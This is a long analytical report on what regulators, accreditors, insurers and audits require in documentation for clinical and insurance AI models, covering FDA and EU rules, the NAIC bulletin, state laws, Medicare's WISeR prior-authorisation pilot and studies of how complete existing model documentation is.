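The FDA set out its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version in January. Critics of the earlier version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. Hospital committees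 will therefore probably see more products that no regulator has reviewed. The FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

### What goes in the file and what reaches users

For software that counts as a device, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what an application should contain. The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and had not finalised it by October 2026. The guidance was on the agency's second-tier list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027.

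The draft is a set of recommendations, and even the final version will not bind makers. Some of the rules behind it do, however. Labelling must give adequate directions for safe use, and the maker must report deaths and serious injuries. The main differences between the regulator's file and the user's labelling are:

| Subject | What the FDA would see | What users would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent | A high-level description of the method |
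| Development data | Named sites, dates, cleaning steps, who labelled the cases and how much they disagreed | Sources, sites, sample size, demographic mix, and how the developers established the right answers |
| Testing | Full protocol and statistical plan, changes made during the study, an account of every patient enrolled | A summary of the study, its pass marks and its results |
| Risk | Risk management file, with each hazard and the measures against it | Known limitations and warnings |
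| Version | Differences between the version tested and the version released, and their likely effect on safety | An identifier that changes with each new version |
| Monitoring | The maker's plan for finding and correcting a fall in performance, if it relies on one to control risk | Instructions for any monitoring that users must do |

Some of these omissions do little harm. A nurse doesn't need the model's training settings, which a competitor could use. The missing risk file matters more. Suppose the maker counts on a second doctor's review to guard against over-reliance, but the hospital has no second doctor at night. The committee could spot the problem only if it knew that the maker was relying on that review. The regulatory reader of IBM's fraud FactSheet asked for this kind of information.

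A hospital should also ask whether the maker tested the version on sale. The FDA wants any differences between the tested version and the one on sale explained, partly so that it can tell whether anyone adjusted the model after seeing the test results. Buyers have reason to want the same explanation, but the draft does not list these differences among the items for labelling.

The labelling the FDA asks for is fuller than most short model cards. The FDA counts administrators who decide how to deploy a device among its users, along with clinicians, technicians and sometimes patients, so the labelling has to cover installation as well as daily use. For installation, one of the FDA's examples is a field called "sex", which may record sex at birth in the maker's data and self-reported sex in the hospital's. Where a hospital can choose the alert threshold, the labelling should explain when to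 change it and how a clinician can tell which threshold is in use.

Most authorised devices also have a public summary. It should describe the type of model, the size and source of the datasets, the patients in them, the uncertainty of the predictions and any plan for updates. Makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and researchers have found many gaps in published summaries. A buyer can read the summary before contacting the supplier, so it is a sensible place to start.

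### Whose data, and which patients

Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, has said that makers must train AI on data that reflect the intended population and should validate it in that population, MedTech Dive reports. Many developers use "validation" for the stage at which they tune a model, but the FDA reserves the word for objective evidence that a finished device does what it is intended to do. A claim that a model was "validated on 5,000 patients" could mean either, so documentation should state whether any of those patients' data were used in development.

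The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate. The Duke mortality model, tested at three hospitals in one North Carolina health system, would probably not meet these recommendations.

Testing a model at sites that didn't supply its training data helps to expose shortcuts. If photographs of skin cancer often include a ruler and photographs of harmless moles do not, a model may learn to look for rulers. It would still score well on photographs from the same clinic, but a test at a clinic that doesn't use rulers would reveal the mistake. Data from abroad can create a similar problem if patients or medical practice differ, so makers who use such data should explain how the patients and practice compare with those in the US.

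The FDA also asks for results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, site and equipment, and by threshold if the user can choose one. The results belong in the labelling as well as the file. A maker needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup; otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough.

This can leave very little evidence about small groups. The draft includes an invented study of 25,000 patients, of whom 0.3% are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. If the disease were as common among those 75 people as in the whole study, about 15 of them would have it. If the model found 13 of the 15, its sensitivity in this group would be 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 96%.

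Some devices need to be tested together with the doctors who use them. For software that helps doctors read scans, the usual evidence is a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. A high AUC for the software alone would not show whether doctors used its advice well, so buyers should check which kind of study the labelling describes.

### The FDA's example model card

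The FDA suggests a model card as one way to organise the labelling or the public summary, but does not require one. Its example has sections on the device, regulatory status, description, performance and limitations, risk management, and development. The example gives more space to clinical use than the 2018 model card does. The maker would state where the device fits in a patient's care, how much it automates compared with usual practice, and how a hospital can test and monitor it locally.

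The FDA based the model card's order and format on research with users, and wanted people without technical training to understand the card. It recommends that digital cards let readers open each section as needed, the layered approach the Dutch clinicians favoured. It also cites research in which model cards increased users' trust and understanding.

The draft also contains an example of a public summary for an imaginary ECG program that screens people over 22 for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart muscle. The invented validation study covers five US health systems, and 20% of its patients have the disease. The program has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%, so for every 1,000 patients screened:

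| | With Disease X | Without Disease X |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags the patient | 168 | 136 |
| Program does not flag the patient | 32 | 664 |

The passage headed "Plain Language" gives the 168 and the 136, as a buyer would want, but readers must subtract 168 from 200 to find the 32 missed patients. It also gives a figure of about two patients assessed for each extra true case found, based on a measure called the number needed to predict. A clinic manager could reasonably take this to mean two ECGs for each case found, when 1,000 ECGs for 168 cases is about six each.

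The 20% prevalence also needs scrutiny, because everyone in the study had a heart ultrasound within 30 days of the ECG, and doctors do not usually order one without a reason. If a hospital used the program to screen adults more widely, the disease might be much rarer. At a prevalence of 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the program would flag about 17 patients with the disease and 167 without it. About 9% of its alerts would be right, compared with 55% in the study.

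Two other details show why a reviewer should compare the parts of a summary. The study excluded patients with pacemakers, but the indications for use at the top of the summary do not mention them. And the table comparing the program with an older device lists a sensitivity of 87% for the program and 82% for the older device. The 87% matches the result on patients set aside from the two hospital networks that supplied the training data. In the five-system study, the program's sensitivity was 84%, and a lead of two percentage points over the older device could be due to chance.

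The example is an illustration, so it is not evidence that real summaries contain these faults. But the regulator wrote it using a template, and the faults still occurred.

### Generative AI

Sensitivity and specificity are hard to apply to software that writes a different answer each time. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA paper contains 26 questions on subjects including risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards and AI agents. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way at the time.

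According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the FDA proposes to base its requirements on how much the output matters clinically and how independently the device acts. A program that drafts a letter for a doctor to check would face lighter requirements than one that adjusts a dose by itself. Evaluation would resemble physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

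The paper also raises the idea of a master file for the general-purpose model on which a device depends. Under the FDA's existing master file system, one company gives the agency confidential information that another company can refer to in an application without seeing it. A master file would help when a supplier cannot answer questions about another firm's language model inside its product. The regulator would have the answers, but the supplier and the hospital might not receive them.

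Makers may have to monitor the underlying model for changes, as well as their own product. None of this is settled, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice.

### The European Union

Two EU laws affect documentation for clinical AI. The older one, the Medical Device Regulation, may cover software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, as Lohachab and colleagues note. The maker must prepare technical documentation on the device's purpose, patients, users, design, risks and testing. The maker also needs a clinical evaluation, a reasoned judgement of the evidence that the device is safe and works, and a plan for monitoring the device after it is sold.

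For all but the lowest-risk devices, an organisation called a notified body checks the maker's work before sale, including whether the clinical evidence is adequate. Users receive instructions that cover the device's intended purpose, patients and users, as well as its contraindications, performance and remaining risks.

The second law, the AI Act of 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. Article 11 requires technical documentation before sale and obliges the provider to keep it up to date. The provider can put the documents for both laws in a single file. Annex IV lists the contents, several of which go beyond an ordinary device file:

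- the main design choices and the assumptions behind them
- where the training data came from, and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned them
- accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom the system will be used
- foreseeable unintended outcomes, including discrimination
- measures that allow a person to oversee the system
- test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed

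Article 13 requires the provider to give the organisation using the system instructions that state its intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight measures and the information needed to interpret its output. The provider has to include two of the facts clinicians most wanted, performance for particular groups and information about the training and test data, only "when appropriate". A notified body could therefore read a full account of the training data while a hospital receives a sentence or two.

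The AI Act makes the instructions for use more important, because a hospital that uses a high-risk system has to monitor it on the basis of those instructions. If they don't include the expected sensitivity, staff cannot tell when sensitivity has fallen.

The timetable for these duties is less clear than their content. The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied them to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. The following month it proposed a wider revision of the device rules, under which the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. In August 2026, Lohachab and colleagues still expected the requirements to change. Many published summaries give the original date, so suppliers and hospitals should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

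### Accreditors examine the organisation

An accreditor checks whether an organisation meets a set of standards, and does not authorise products for sale. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and CHAI, the coalition behind the Applied Model Card, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency towards patients, data security, ongoing quality checks, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

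The guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to add detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. A hospital that follows the guidance would need to keep its own records, such as a policy on who approves AI tools and evidence that someone monitors them. It would also need information from suppliers about testing and known limits, which is another reason to ask for a completed model card.

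URAC, an independent accreditor, launched an AI programme in 2025 for both developers and users. Pennic (2026) reports in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* that the programme's standards cover management of AI throughout its life, risk reduction, continuous monitoring and transparency. URAC accredited the first three organisations in August 2026, none of them hospitals: Guidehealth, which runs population health platforms; RediMinds, an AI consultancy that also helps resolve disputes; and SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy business.

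The accreditation process led RediMinds to write formal policies on employees' use of unapproved AI tools, restrict what they could enter into public language models, and expand its disclosures. These are sensible precautions, but they concern how staff behave. An accreditation certificate is not evidence that a particular model predicts well, so a buyer should not accept one in place of test results.

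### The demands side by side

The table compares what each body would expect to see, treating the FDA's draft as if it were final:

| Document or programme | Use | Population | Performance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA technical file | Users, setting, workflow, degree of automation | Patients, sites and equipment in the training and test data | Full protocol and results, including subgroups | Risk management file; security tests |
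| FDA labelling | Instructions; required inputs; meaning of the output | Source, size and demographic mix of the data | Results with confidence intervals, by subgroup and threshold | Known limitations and warnings |
| EU technical documentation | Purpose, users, design choices, human oversight | Intended patients; origin and selection of the data | Signed test reports; accuracy for particular groups | Risk management; unintended outcomes; monitoring plan |
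| EU instructions for use | Purpose; how to interpret the output and oversee the system | Intended patients; details of the data when appropriate | Accuracy; results for particular groups when appropriate | Contraindications; remaining and foreseeable risks |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | The hospital's policy and the people responsible | Whether the supplier's tests covered patients like the hospital's own | Continuing checks after deployment | Assessment of bias; reports of safety events |
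| URAC accreditation | How the organisation manages AI in daily work | Not one of its four main areas | Continuous monitoring | Measures to reduce risk; rules for staff |

A supplier selling in both the US and the EU could reuse much of its material, since both technical files cover purpose, data, testing and risk. A model card would cover only part of this material. When Lohachab and colleagues designed theirs, they collected provisions from the two EU laws, three FDA documents and a reporting guideline, and reduced them to 98 distinct provisions that they could fully classify. Fields in a card could represent 51 of these. Another 21 needed a record of reviews and versions, either alongside the card or instead of it, and 26 were outside the scope of their framework. Language models did most of the extraction, and roughly a third of what they extracted was wrong when checked against a reference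 set, so these counts are approximate.

The regulators' rows cover how a product performs in the maker's studies, but they include no requirement for a result from the hospital that is about to buy it. The accreditors' rows deal more with local conditions, but an organisation could meet those requirements with good procedures and a mediocre model.

Only the last two rows could apply to decision support that qualifies for the US exemption, and both are voluntary. A hospital considering such a model can still send the supplier the FDA's list for labelling as a set of questions. The list is public and specific, and a supplier with other products under FDA review will already have answered similar questions. However, the hospital cannot make the supplier reply or have the FDA check the answers.

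## What do health insurers and insurance regulators ask to see?

A US state insurance regulator can make an insurer open its files, a power that hospitals don't have over their suppliers. States license insurers, investigate complaints and examine how companies treat their customers. These powers cover decisions about claims, whether a clerk or a model made them.

In 2025, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which the states' chief insurance regulators belong, surveyed health insurers in 16 states. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, reports results from the survey in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). Of the insurers surveyed, 92% were using AI or machine learning, planning to use it, or planning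 to explore it, and 83% were working with outside companies on it. The 92% figure doesn't show how many insurers had a model running.

### What insurers use models for

| Use | What the model estimates | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | How suspicious a claim or a clinic's billing looks | An honest clinic faces an investigation or waits for its money |
| Prior authorisation | Whether a requested treatment meets the coverage rules | A patient goes without treatment or gets it late |
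| Risk scoring | The future costs of a member or group | The insurer sets a budget or a group's premium too high or too low |
| Choosing members for care programmes | Who would gain from extra help, such as regular calls from a nurse | A sick person never receives an offer |

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* distinguishes prior authorisation, which happens before the patient receives care, from claims review, which often happens afterwards and determines whether the insurer will pay and how much. Patients have similar appeal rights in both.

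Because of those rights, insurers need a record of each decision as well as a document about the model. A doctor who distrusts a sepsis score can ignore it, but a patient whose insurer refuses an operation has to contest the decision, usually without seeing the model. A general description of the software is little help with that. The patient's doctor needs to know which coverage rule the request failed and which records the reviewer read. An examiner reviewing the case two years later also needs to know which version of the model was running, what it recommended and whether a person changed the result.

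Fraud models need a record of this kind too, because a flag can lead to an accusation. (The Medicaid fraud model in IBM's study only found relevant policy for investigators.) The document should state what evidence an investigator must find before the insurer stops a payment, and how the developers identified past fraud. If they used completed investigations, the model has learned from clinics that investigators chose to examine, and may keep flagging the same kinds of clinic.

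KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that several large insurers have faced lawsuits and congressional investigations over refusals based on algorithms, which often ran without human oversight and sharply increased refusals of care after a hospital stay.

### When a model predicts cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model of a type that health systems and insurers use to choose patients for care programmes. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme. The rest of the top 45% were referred to their own doctors, who decided whether they should join.

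The model's score predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the next year. The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

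The disparity arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than equally ill white patients, partly due to greater difficulty getting care. Patients whose illnesses went untreated had low predicted costs, which the hospital treated as a sign of low need. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 18% to 47%.

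They also trained their own models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% of patients by predicted value with a model that predicted total cost, and 27% with one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

Ordinary performance figures would not have revealed the problem. AUC, calibration and even separate results for each ethnic group could all look good, because each compares the predictions with actual costs. The documentation has to state what the model predicts and how that differs from what its users care about. For this model, it might say:

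> The score estimates total spending on a member over the next 12 months, not how ill the member is or how much they would gain from the programme. Members who have trouble getting care will tend to score too low. Insurers should compare the health of different groups at the same score before using it to choose members.

Models for prior authorisation can have a similar gap. As evidence that the technology is promising, CMS cites a pilot in which a model closely matched a group of physicians' recommendations about back surgery. A physician's recommendation is different from a decision about whether a request meets Medicare's coverage rules, and neither shows whether the patient would have benefited. A model trained on an insurer's past decisions would also learn to repeat the insurer's wrongful refusals and score well on a test that counted those refusals as correct.

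### The NAIC bulletin

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*. It has no force until a state issues it, and by late 2025 about half the states had done so in some form. The bulletin mostly applies existing law, including rules against unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling, to insurers' decisions that involve AI. It also describes what regulators may ask for.

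Each insurer should have a written programme for AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. The controls should be stricter where a mistake could do more harm, and they should also reflect how far people are involved in the final decision. In an investigation or examination, the regulator may ask for:

- the written programme and evidence that staff follow it
- records of where the data came from, their quality and any analysis of bias
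- the standards and thresholds the insurer used to develop and oversee a model
- results of validation, testing and audits, including checks for drift
- contracts with suppliers, and the checks the insurer made before buying

The last item is important because so many insurers work with outside companies. Under the bulletin, an insurer remains responsible for decisions it makes with a bought model, and it should seek contract terms that let it audit the supplier and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators. An insurer with such a contract is much more likely to get test results than a small hospital that relies on a supplier's goodwill.

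The bulletin sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a particular test for bias, so an insurer could have a complete set of policies and still use a poor model. It also does not cover traditional Medicare or the many employer plans in which the employer pays the claims itself, because state insurance regulators do not oversee them.

The NAIC has since drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool so that examiners in different states ask similar questions. The version prepared for testing has four parts:

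| Part | What the insurer would supply |
|---|---|
| Extent of use | How many AI systems it has in each area of business, and how many affect consumers |
| Governance | Who approves, tests and monitors them |
| High-risk systems | Details of the individual models that could do most harm |
| Data | The types and sources of data that go into the models |

Twelve states agreed to pilot the tool in 2026, and the NAIC planned to revise it in response, so insurers should treat the pilot version's wording as provisional. Examiners do not have to use every part. The third part most resembles a model card, but an insurer that classified its prior-authorisation software as low-risk might never have to complete it, so examiners should check the classification first.

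### Duties in Colorado and California

Colorado goes further than the bulletin. A 2021 law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models that rely on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's Regulation 10-1-1, which sets out how insurers must govern these models, at first covered only life insurers. Since October 2025 it has also covered health benefit plans. An insurer has to keep:

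- an up-to-date inventory of the models and data sources, with each model's version, purpose and outputs
- an explanation of every material change to the inventory
- a description of its tests for unfair discrimination, including the methods, assumptions, results and any steps taken afterwards
- a record of how it monitors performance and allows for drift
- an account of how it chooses outside suppliers

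Insurers must also report on their compliance every year. A model that uses only the insurer's own claims data may fall outside these duties, because the law concerns outside data such as credit histories and shopping habits. Testing can also miss a problem, as the care-programme model illustrates. Comparing predicted with actual costs in each ethnic group would have found little wrong. To find the problem, the insurer would have had to compare how ill people with the same score were in each group.

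Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Software that assists with these decisions must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and cannot rely solely on group data. The insurer must also let the regulator inspect the software. To comply, an insurer needs to be able to show what information the software used for each patient.

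### What actuaries have to write down

Actuaries estimate insurers' future costs and help set prices. In the United States, their professional standard on models, ASOP 56, took effect in October 2020. It applies to actuaries in every field of insurance when they design, choose, use or review a model, including one that somebody else built.

The actuary should check that the model suits its intended purpose and understand its important weaknesses. If the model comes from an outside supplier, the actuary should make a reasonable attempt to understand the designer's original purpose for it, how it generally works, what its results are most sensitive to, and its strengths and weaknesses. The actuary's report should disclose the model's purpose, its material limitations and any reliance on other people's work.

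The question about the designer's purpose is the right one to ask about the care-programme model. A model that predicts costs may be suitable for setting a budget, but an actuary asked to use it to choose patients would have to notice that the purpose had changed.

ASOP 56 also has a useful test for documentation, which is whether another actuary qualified in the same field could assess the work from it. Few standards specify the reader so precisely. But actuaries need only "consider" preparing such documentation, and the standard does not bind data scientists. A fraud or prior-authorisation model may reach users without any actuary having worked on it.

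### WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted review

On 1 January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, where "Model" means a way of organising and paying for reviews). It runs in six states and covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as epidural steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors can request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private companies carry out the reviews and may use software to approve requests, but only a clinician may refuse one.

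The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for records in January and sued for them in March. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) lists the records EFF wanted, including contracts, training manuals and any tests for accuracy, bias or invented output. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced over 800 more pages on 27 October.

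The October records include letters from CMS to four of the six companies, which Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes for Newsweek:

| Company and state | What CMS raised | Reply in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three | Took "full responsibility"; had dealt with most of the causes |
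| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension from 5 January to 5 February | None |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Technical faults that did not affect clinical review; deadlines met by 28 February |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters; questionable patterns of refusal | None |

Most of these are administrative failures that even a very accurate model would not have prevented. They still affect patients. Someone who receives a blank letter cannot tell what to challenge. Senator Cantwell's office describes a man with severe back pain who was refused an injection on 4 March and approved for it on 30 March, over seven weeks after he first applied. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

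The records also show why a document needs to give the dates each version was in use. EFF reports that, about a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Approval rates from any such period would not measure how well the software works.

### What the approval rates can and cannot show

The most quoted figures about WISeR come from Texas, where 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) presents these figures alongside the October records, but the figures are older. EFF's March complaint attributes them to officials, citing the Washington Post. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also cites the Post and adds that the reviewing physicians worked for the contractor, Cohere Health.

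Of every 100 requests, then, 62 were approved at the first stage, physicians approved another 22, and 16 remained unapproved. Nonalgorithmic concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the software did not approve, since 22 is 58% of the remaining 38. "Reversed" is probably too strong, because the software is not allowed to refuse a request and may have passed many of the 38 to a physician without recommending a refusal. The same doubt applies to EFF's argument in the complaint that the AI systems appear to be denying care at high rates. Settling it would require a record of what the software recommended in each of the 38 cases.

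EFF also compares these rates with those in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, where insurers fully or partly approved 92% of requests nationwide in 2024. CMS chose the WISeR treatments because it suspected that doctors were overusing them, so approval rates would likely be lower if it was right. PYMNTS also reports that a CMS official expected some variation from Medicare Advantage at the start, and that Cohere Health's chief medical officer expected approval rates to improve as doctors learned what to submit.

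The difference between states is harder to explain. Madley and Wolf (2026) report in *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* that one contractor approved only 47% of the requests it decided in Washington up to 30 March. The requests there may have been weaker, the local coverage rules may have been different, or the contractor may have applied the rules more strictly. An approval rate cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not show how many refusals were right.

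### How the companies are paid

A WISeR company earns money from refusals. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS starts with what Medicare would typically have spent, subtracts a discount for refusals that its ordinary contractors would have made anyway, pays the company a share of the rest, and adjusts the amount for quality.

Suppose a treatment usually costs Medicare $5,000 and the discount is 3%, which leaves $4,850. According to EFF's complaint, the company's share is up to 20%, so it would receive as much as $970 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. EFF found in the September records that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, or about $49 to $97 in this example.

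CMS argues that other features discourage wrongful refusals. A company is not paid for a refusal that is later overturned, and it has to cover the cost of another review each time a doctor resubmits a request. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company from the pilot. These are real deterrents, but the loss of payment depends on somebody challenging the refusal. If a company wrongly refused 100 requests and doctors got 40 overturned, it would still be paid $58,200 for the other 60 unless an audit found them.

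Readers of the documentation need to know the payment formula because the person who sets the threshold for sending a request to a clinician may work for a company that gains from refusals. A hospital would similarly want to know if a supplier had paid for the only study of its product. The formula is not evidence that any clinician refused a proper request.

### What a document for WISeR would need to contain

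Before choosing the companies, CMS asked applicants what type of data they had used to train their models, which algorithms they planned to use, how they validated their software and how they would manage any adverse effects. It also asked about accreditations, such as URAC's, and how much money they expected to save. Companies could answer all of these questions by describing their approach, without giving an error rate.

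A document that a doctor, an examiner or a patient's lawyer could use would need more:

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Decision | That the software can approve a request or send it to a clinician, but not refuse it |
| Predicted outcome | Whether it estimates compliance with a written coverage rule or what past reviewers would have decided |
| Version | The dates each version was in use, and any period of automatic approval |
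| Payment | The company's share of savings, what it earns from a refusal, and how much a poor quality score costs it |
| Human review | The reviewer's specialty, the time spent on each case, whether the reviewer sees the software's recommendation first, and how often they disagree with it |
| Results | For each treatment and state: approvals at each stage, refusals challenged, refusals overturned |
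| Harm | Length of delays; what happened to patients after a refusal |

The entry on human review would help with the main disagreement about WISeR's safeguards. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that EFF questions whether reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software, while CMS answers that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. They could both be right, because a clinician who spent a minute on each case and agreed with the software 99% of the time would satisfy CMS's requirement but may add little protection.

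CMS already plans to collect some of these facts. Companies must report data such as their approvals, refusals, decision times and reversals. CMS may also track whether refused patients later have more surgery, emergency visits or prescriptions for pain.

The most useful missing figure is the share of refusals that were wrong. It cannot be calculated from appeals because many patients never appeal. CMS could give a random sample of refusals to independent clinicians who do not know the original decision. If they judged 30 out of 200 to be wrong, the error rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. A similar sample of approvals would show how much improper spending the software lets through. CMS says it will audit the companies regularly. If it published these results for each company, doctors and patients could compare Texas with Washington using a better measure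 than approval rates.

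## How complete is the documentation that exists?

Hospital committees, regulators and insurers have written long lists of what they want to know about a model. Researchers have checked documents against similar lists to see how much of this information suppliers provide. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) scored the documents that Epic gives its customers. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) looked for public information on radiology products certified for sale in Europe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device.

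| | Epic models | European radiology products | FDA devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Lu and colleagues | Fehr and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
| Date | Documents from March 2021 | Public information in January 2023 | Devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 |
| Sample | 12 widely adopted models | 14 products from 13 companies | 691 devices |
| Who can read the documents | Epic's customers | Anyone | Anyone |
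| Scoring | Share of applicable items, from a list of 220 | 55 questions, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 | A count for each item, with no overall score |
| Result | Median 39% (range 31% to 47%) | Median 29% (range 6% to 61%) | Sample size missing for 53%, patients' demographics for 96% |

These percentages do not show whose documentation is best, because each group used a different list.

### Epic's model briefs

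Epic calls the documentation for its models "model briefs". Four reviewers at Stanford read the briefs for 12 models, including those for sepsis, falls and missed appointments. They checked each brief against 220 items from 15 guidelines, among them the model card, the Model Facts label and TRIPOD. For each item, a reviewer decided whether it applied to the model and, if so, whether the brief reported it. A fifth person settled disagreements.

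The reviewers gave credit when in doubt. For the item on how the developers tested the model in a new setting before deployment, a brief could get credit just for telling hospitals to contact a support representative. A stricter team would probably have reported a figure below 39%.

All 12 briefs stated what the model predicts, who should use it and how, and its AUC. Many of the gaps concerned how far a reader could rely on that AUC. For example, none gave a confidence interval, and only four described an external validation.

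### Is a guideline for journal papers a fair test?

TRIPOD is the standard for journal papers on prediction models. Its current version, TRIPOD+AI, dates from 2024 and has 27 main items. They cover the source of the data, the participants, the outcome, the predictors, missing values, how the researchers built the model, and how well it performs, including for different groups of patients. Authors should also state who funded the work and whether others can obtain the data and code. Lu and colleagues assessed Epic's briefs against the 2015 version, the only one then available, and the briefs scored 52% on average.

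A product brief doesn't report a study, so some items in such guidelines don't suit it well. Even the Stanford reviewers disagreed about whether a brief should describe how participants enrolled. The table lists some items that were often missing. The last column is a judgement, since the audit did not measure how useful each item was.

| Item | Briefs that reported it | Would a hospital need it? |
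|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals or similar | 0 of 12 | Yes, to tell a precise result from a lucky one |
| Calibration plot | 0 of 12 | Yes, if staff might read scores as probabilities |
| Specificity | 1 of 12 | Yes, to estimate false alerts |
| Amount of missing data | 1 of 12 | Yes, because its own records may have different gaps |
| External validation | 4 of 12 | Yes |
| Results for subgroups | 4 of 12 | Yes |
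| Flowchart of study participants | 0 of 12 | Seldom |
| How to obtain the data | 0 of 12 | Seldom, and suppliers can rarely share patients' records |
| Whether those who judged outcomes knew the predictors | 0 of 9 | Only if the outcome is a matter of opinion, unlike death |

The objection that the test is unfair therefore accounts for some of the gaps but not the most serious ones.

Journal papers often fall short too. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a 2025 review of 28 papers, found that they met 60% of the TRIPOD+AI checklist on average. Only seven addressed class imbalance, and only four addressed updating the model. Epic's 52% looks less unusual beside that average, though the comparison is rough because the review covers one narrow field and uses a newer version of the checklist.

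The choice of guideline can change the result greatly. The same 12 briefs averaged 74% against the Model Facts label for clinicians, but 18% against the ML Test Score, an engineering checklist with many items on deployment and monitoring. A doctor might care most about the first score and a hospital's data scientists about the second, but neither would learn what they need from the overall figure of 39%.

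Lu and colleagues acknowledge that 220 items would burden suppliers and overwhelm readers. Suppliers also had few examples to copy. Only five of the 15 guidelines included a fully completed example, and only one of those examples described a model that a health system had put into use.

### Radiology products in Europe

Fehr and colleagues assessed all 14 products that an independent catalogue listed in class IIb, a medium-to-high-risk category for devices whose errors could seriously harm a patient. They spent up to ten minutes on each company's website, then searched the catalogue, the EU's device database and open-access papers with an author from the company. One researcher scored the answers.

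All 14 products had at least some public information about what goes into the software and what comes out, but much less about the evidence behind it:

- Seven had nothing on the training data.
- Four had no published validation results.
- Five had results for different demographic groups, all of them partial.
- One discussed the harm that a wrong result could cause.
- None described how the company would monitor the product for bias.

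Products with a scientific paper scored between 23% and 61%, and those without one scored between 6% and 12%. The audit therefore partly measured whether a company had published research. The EU database added little because it contained only four of the products and had no information on how their makers had developed or tested them.

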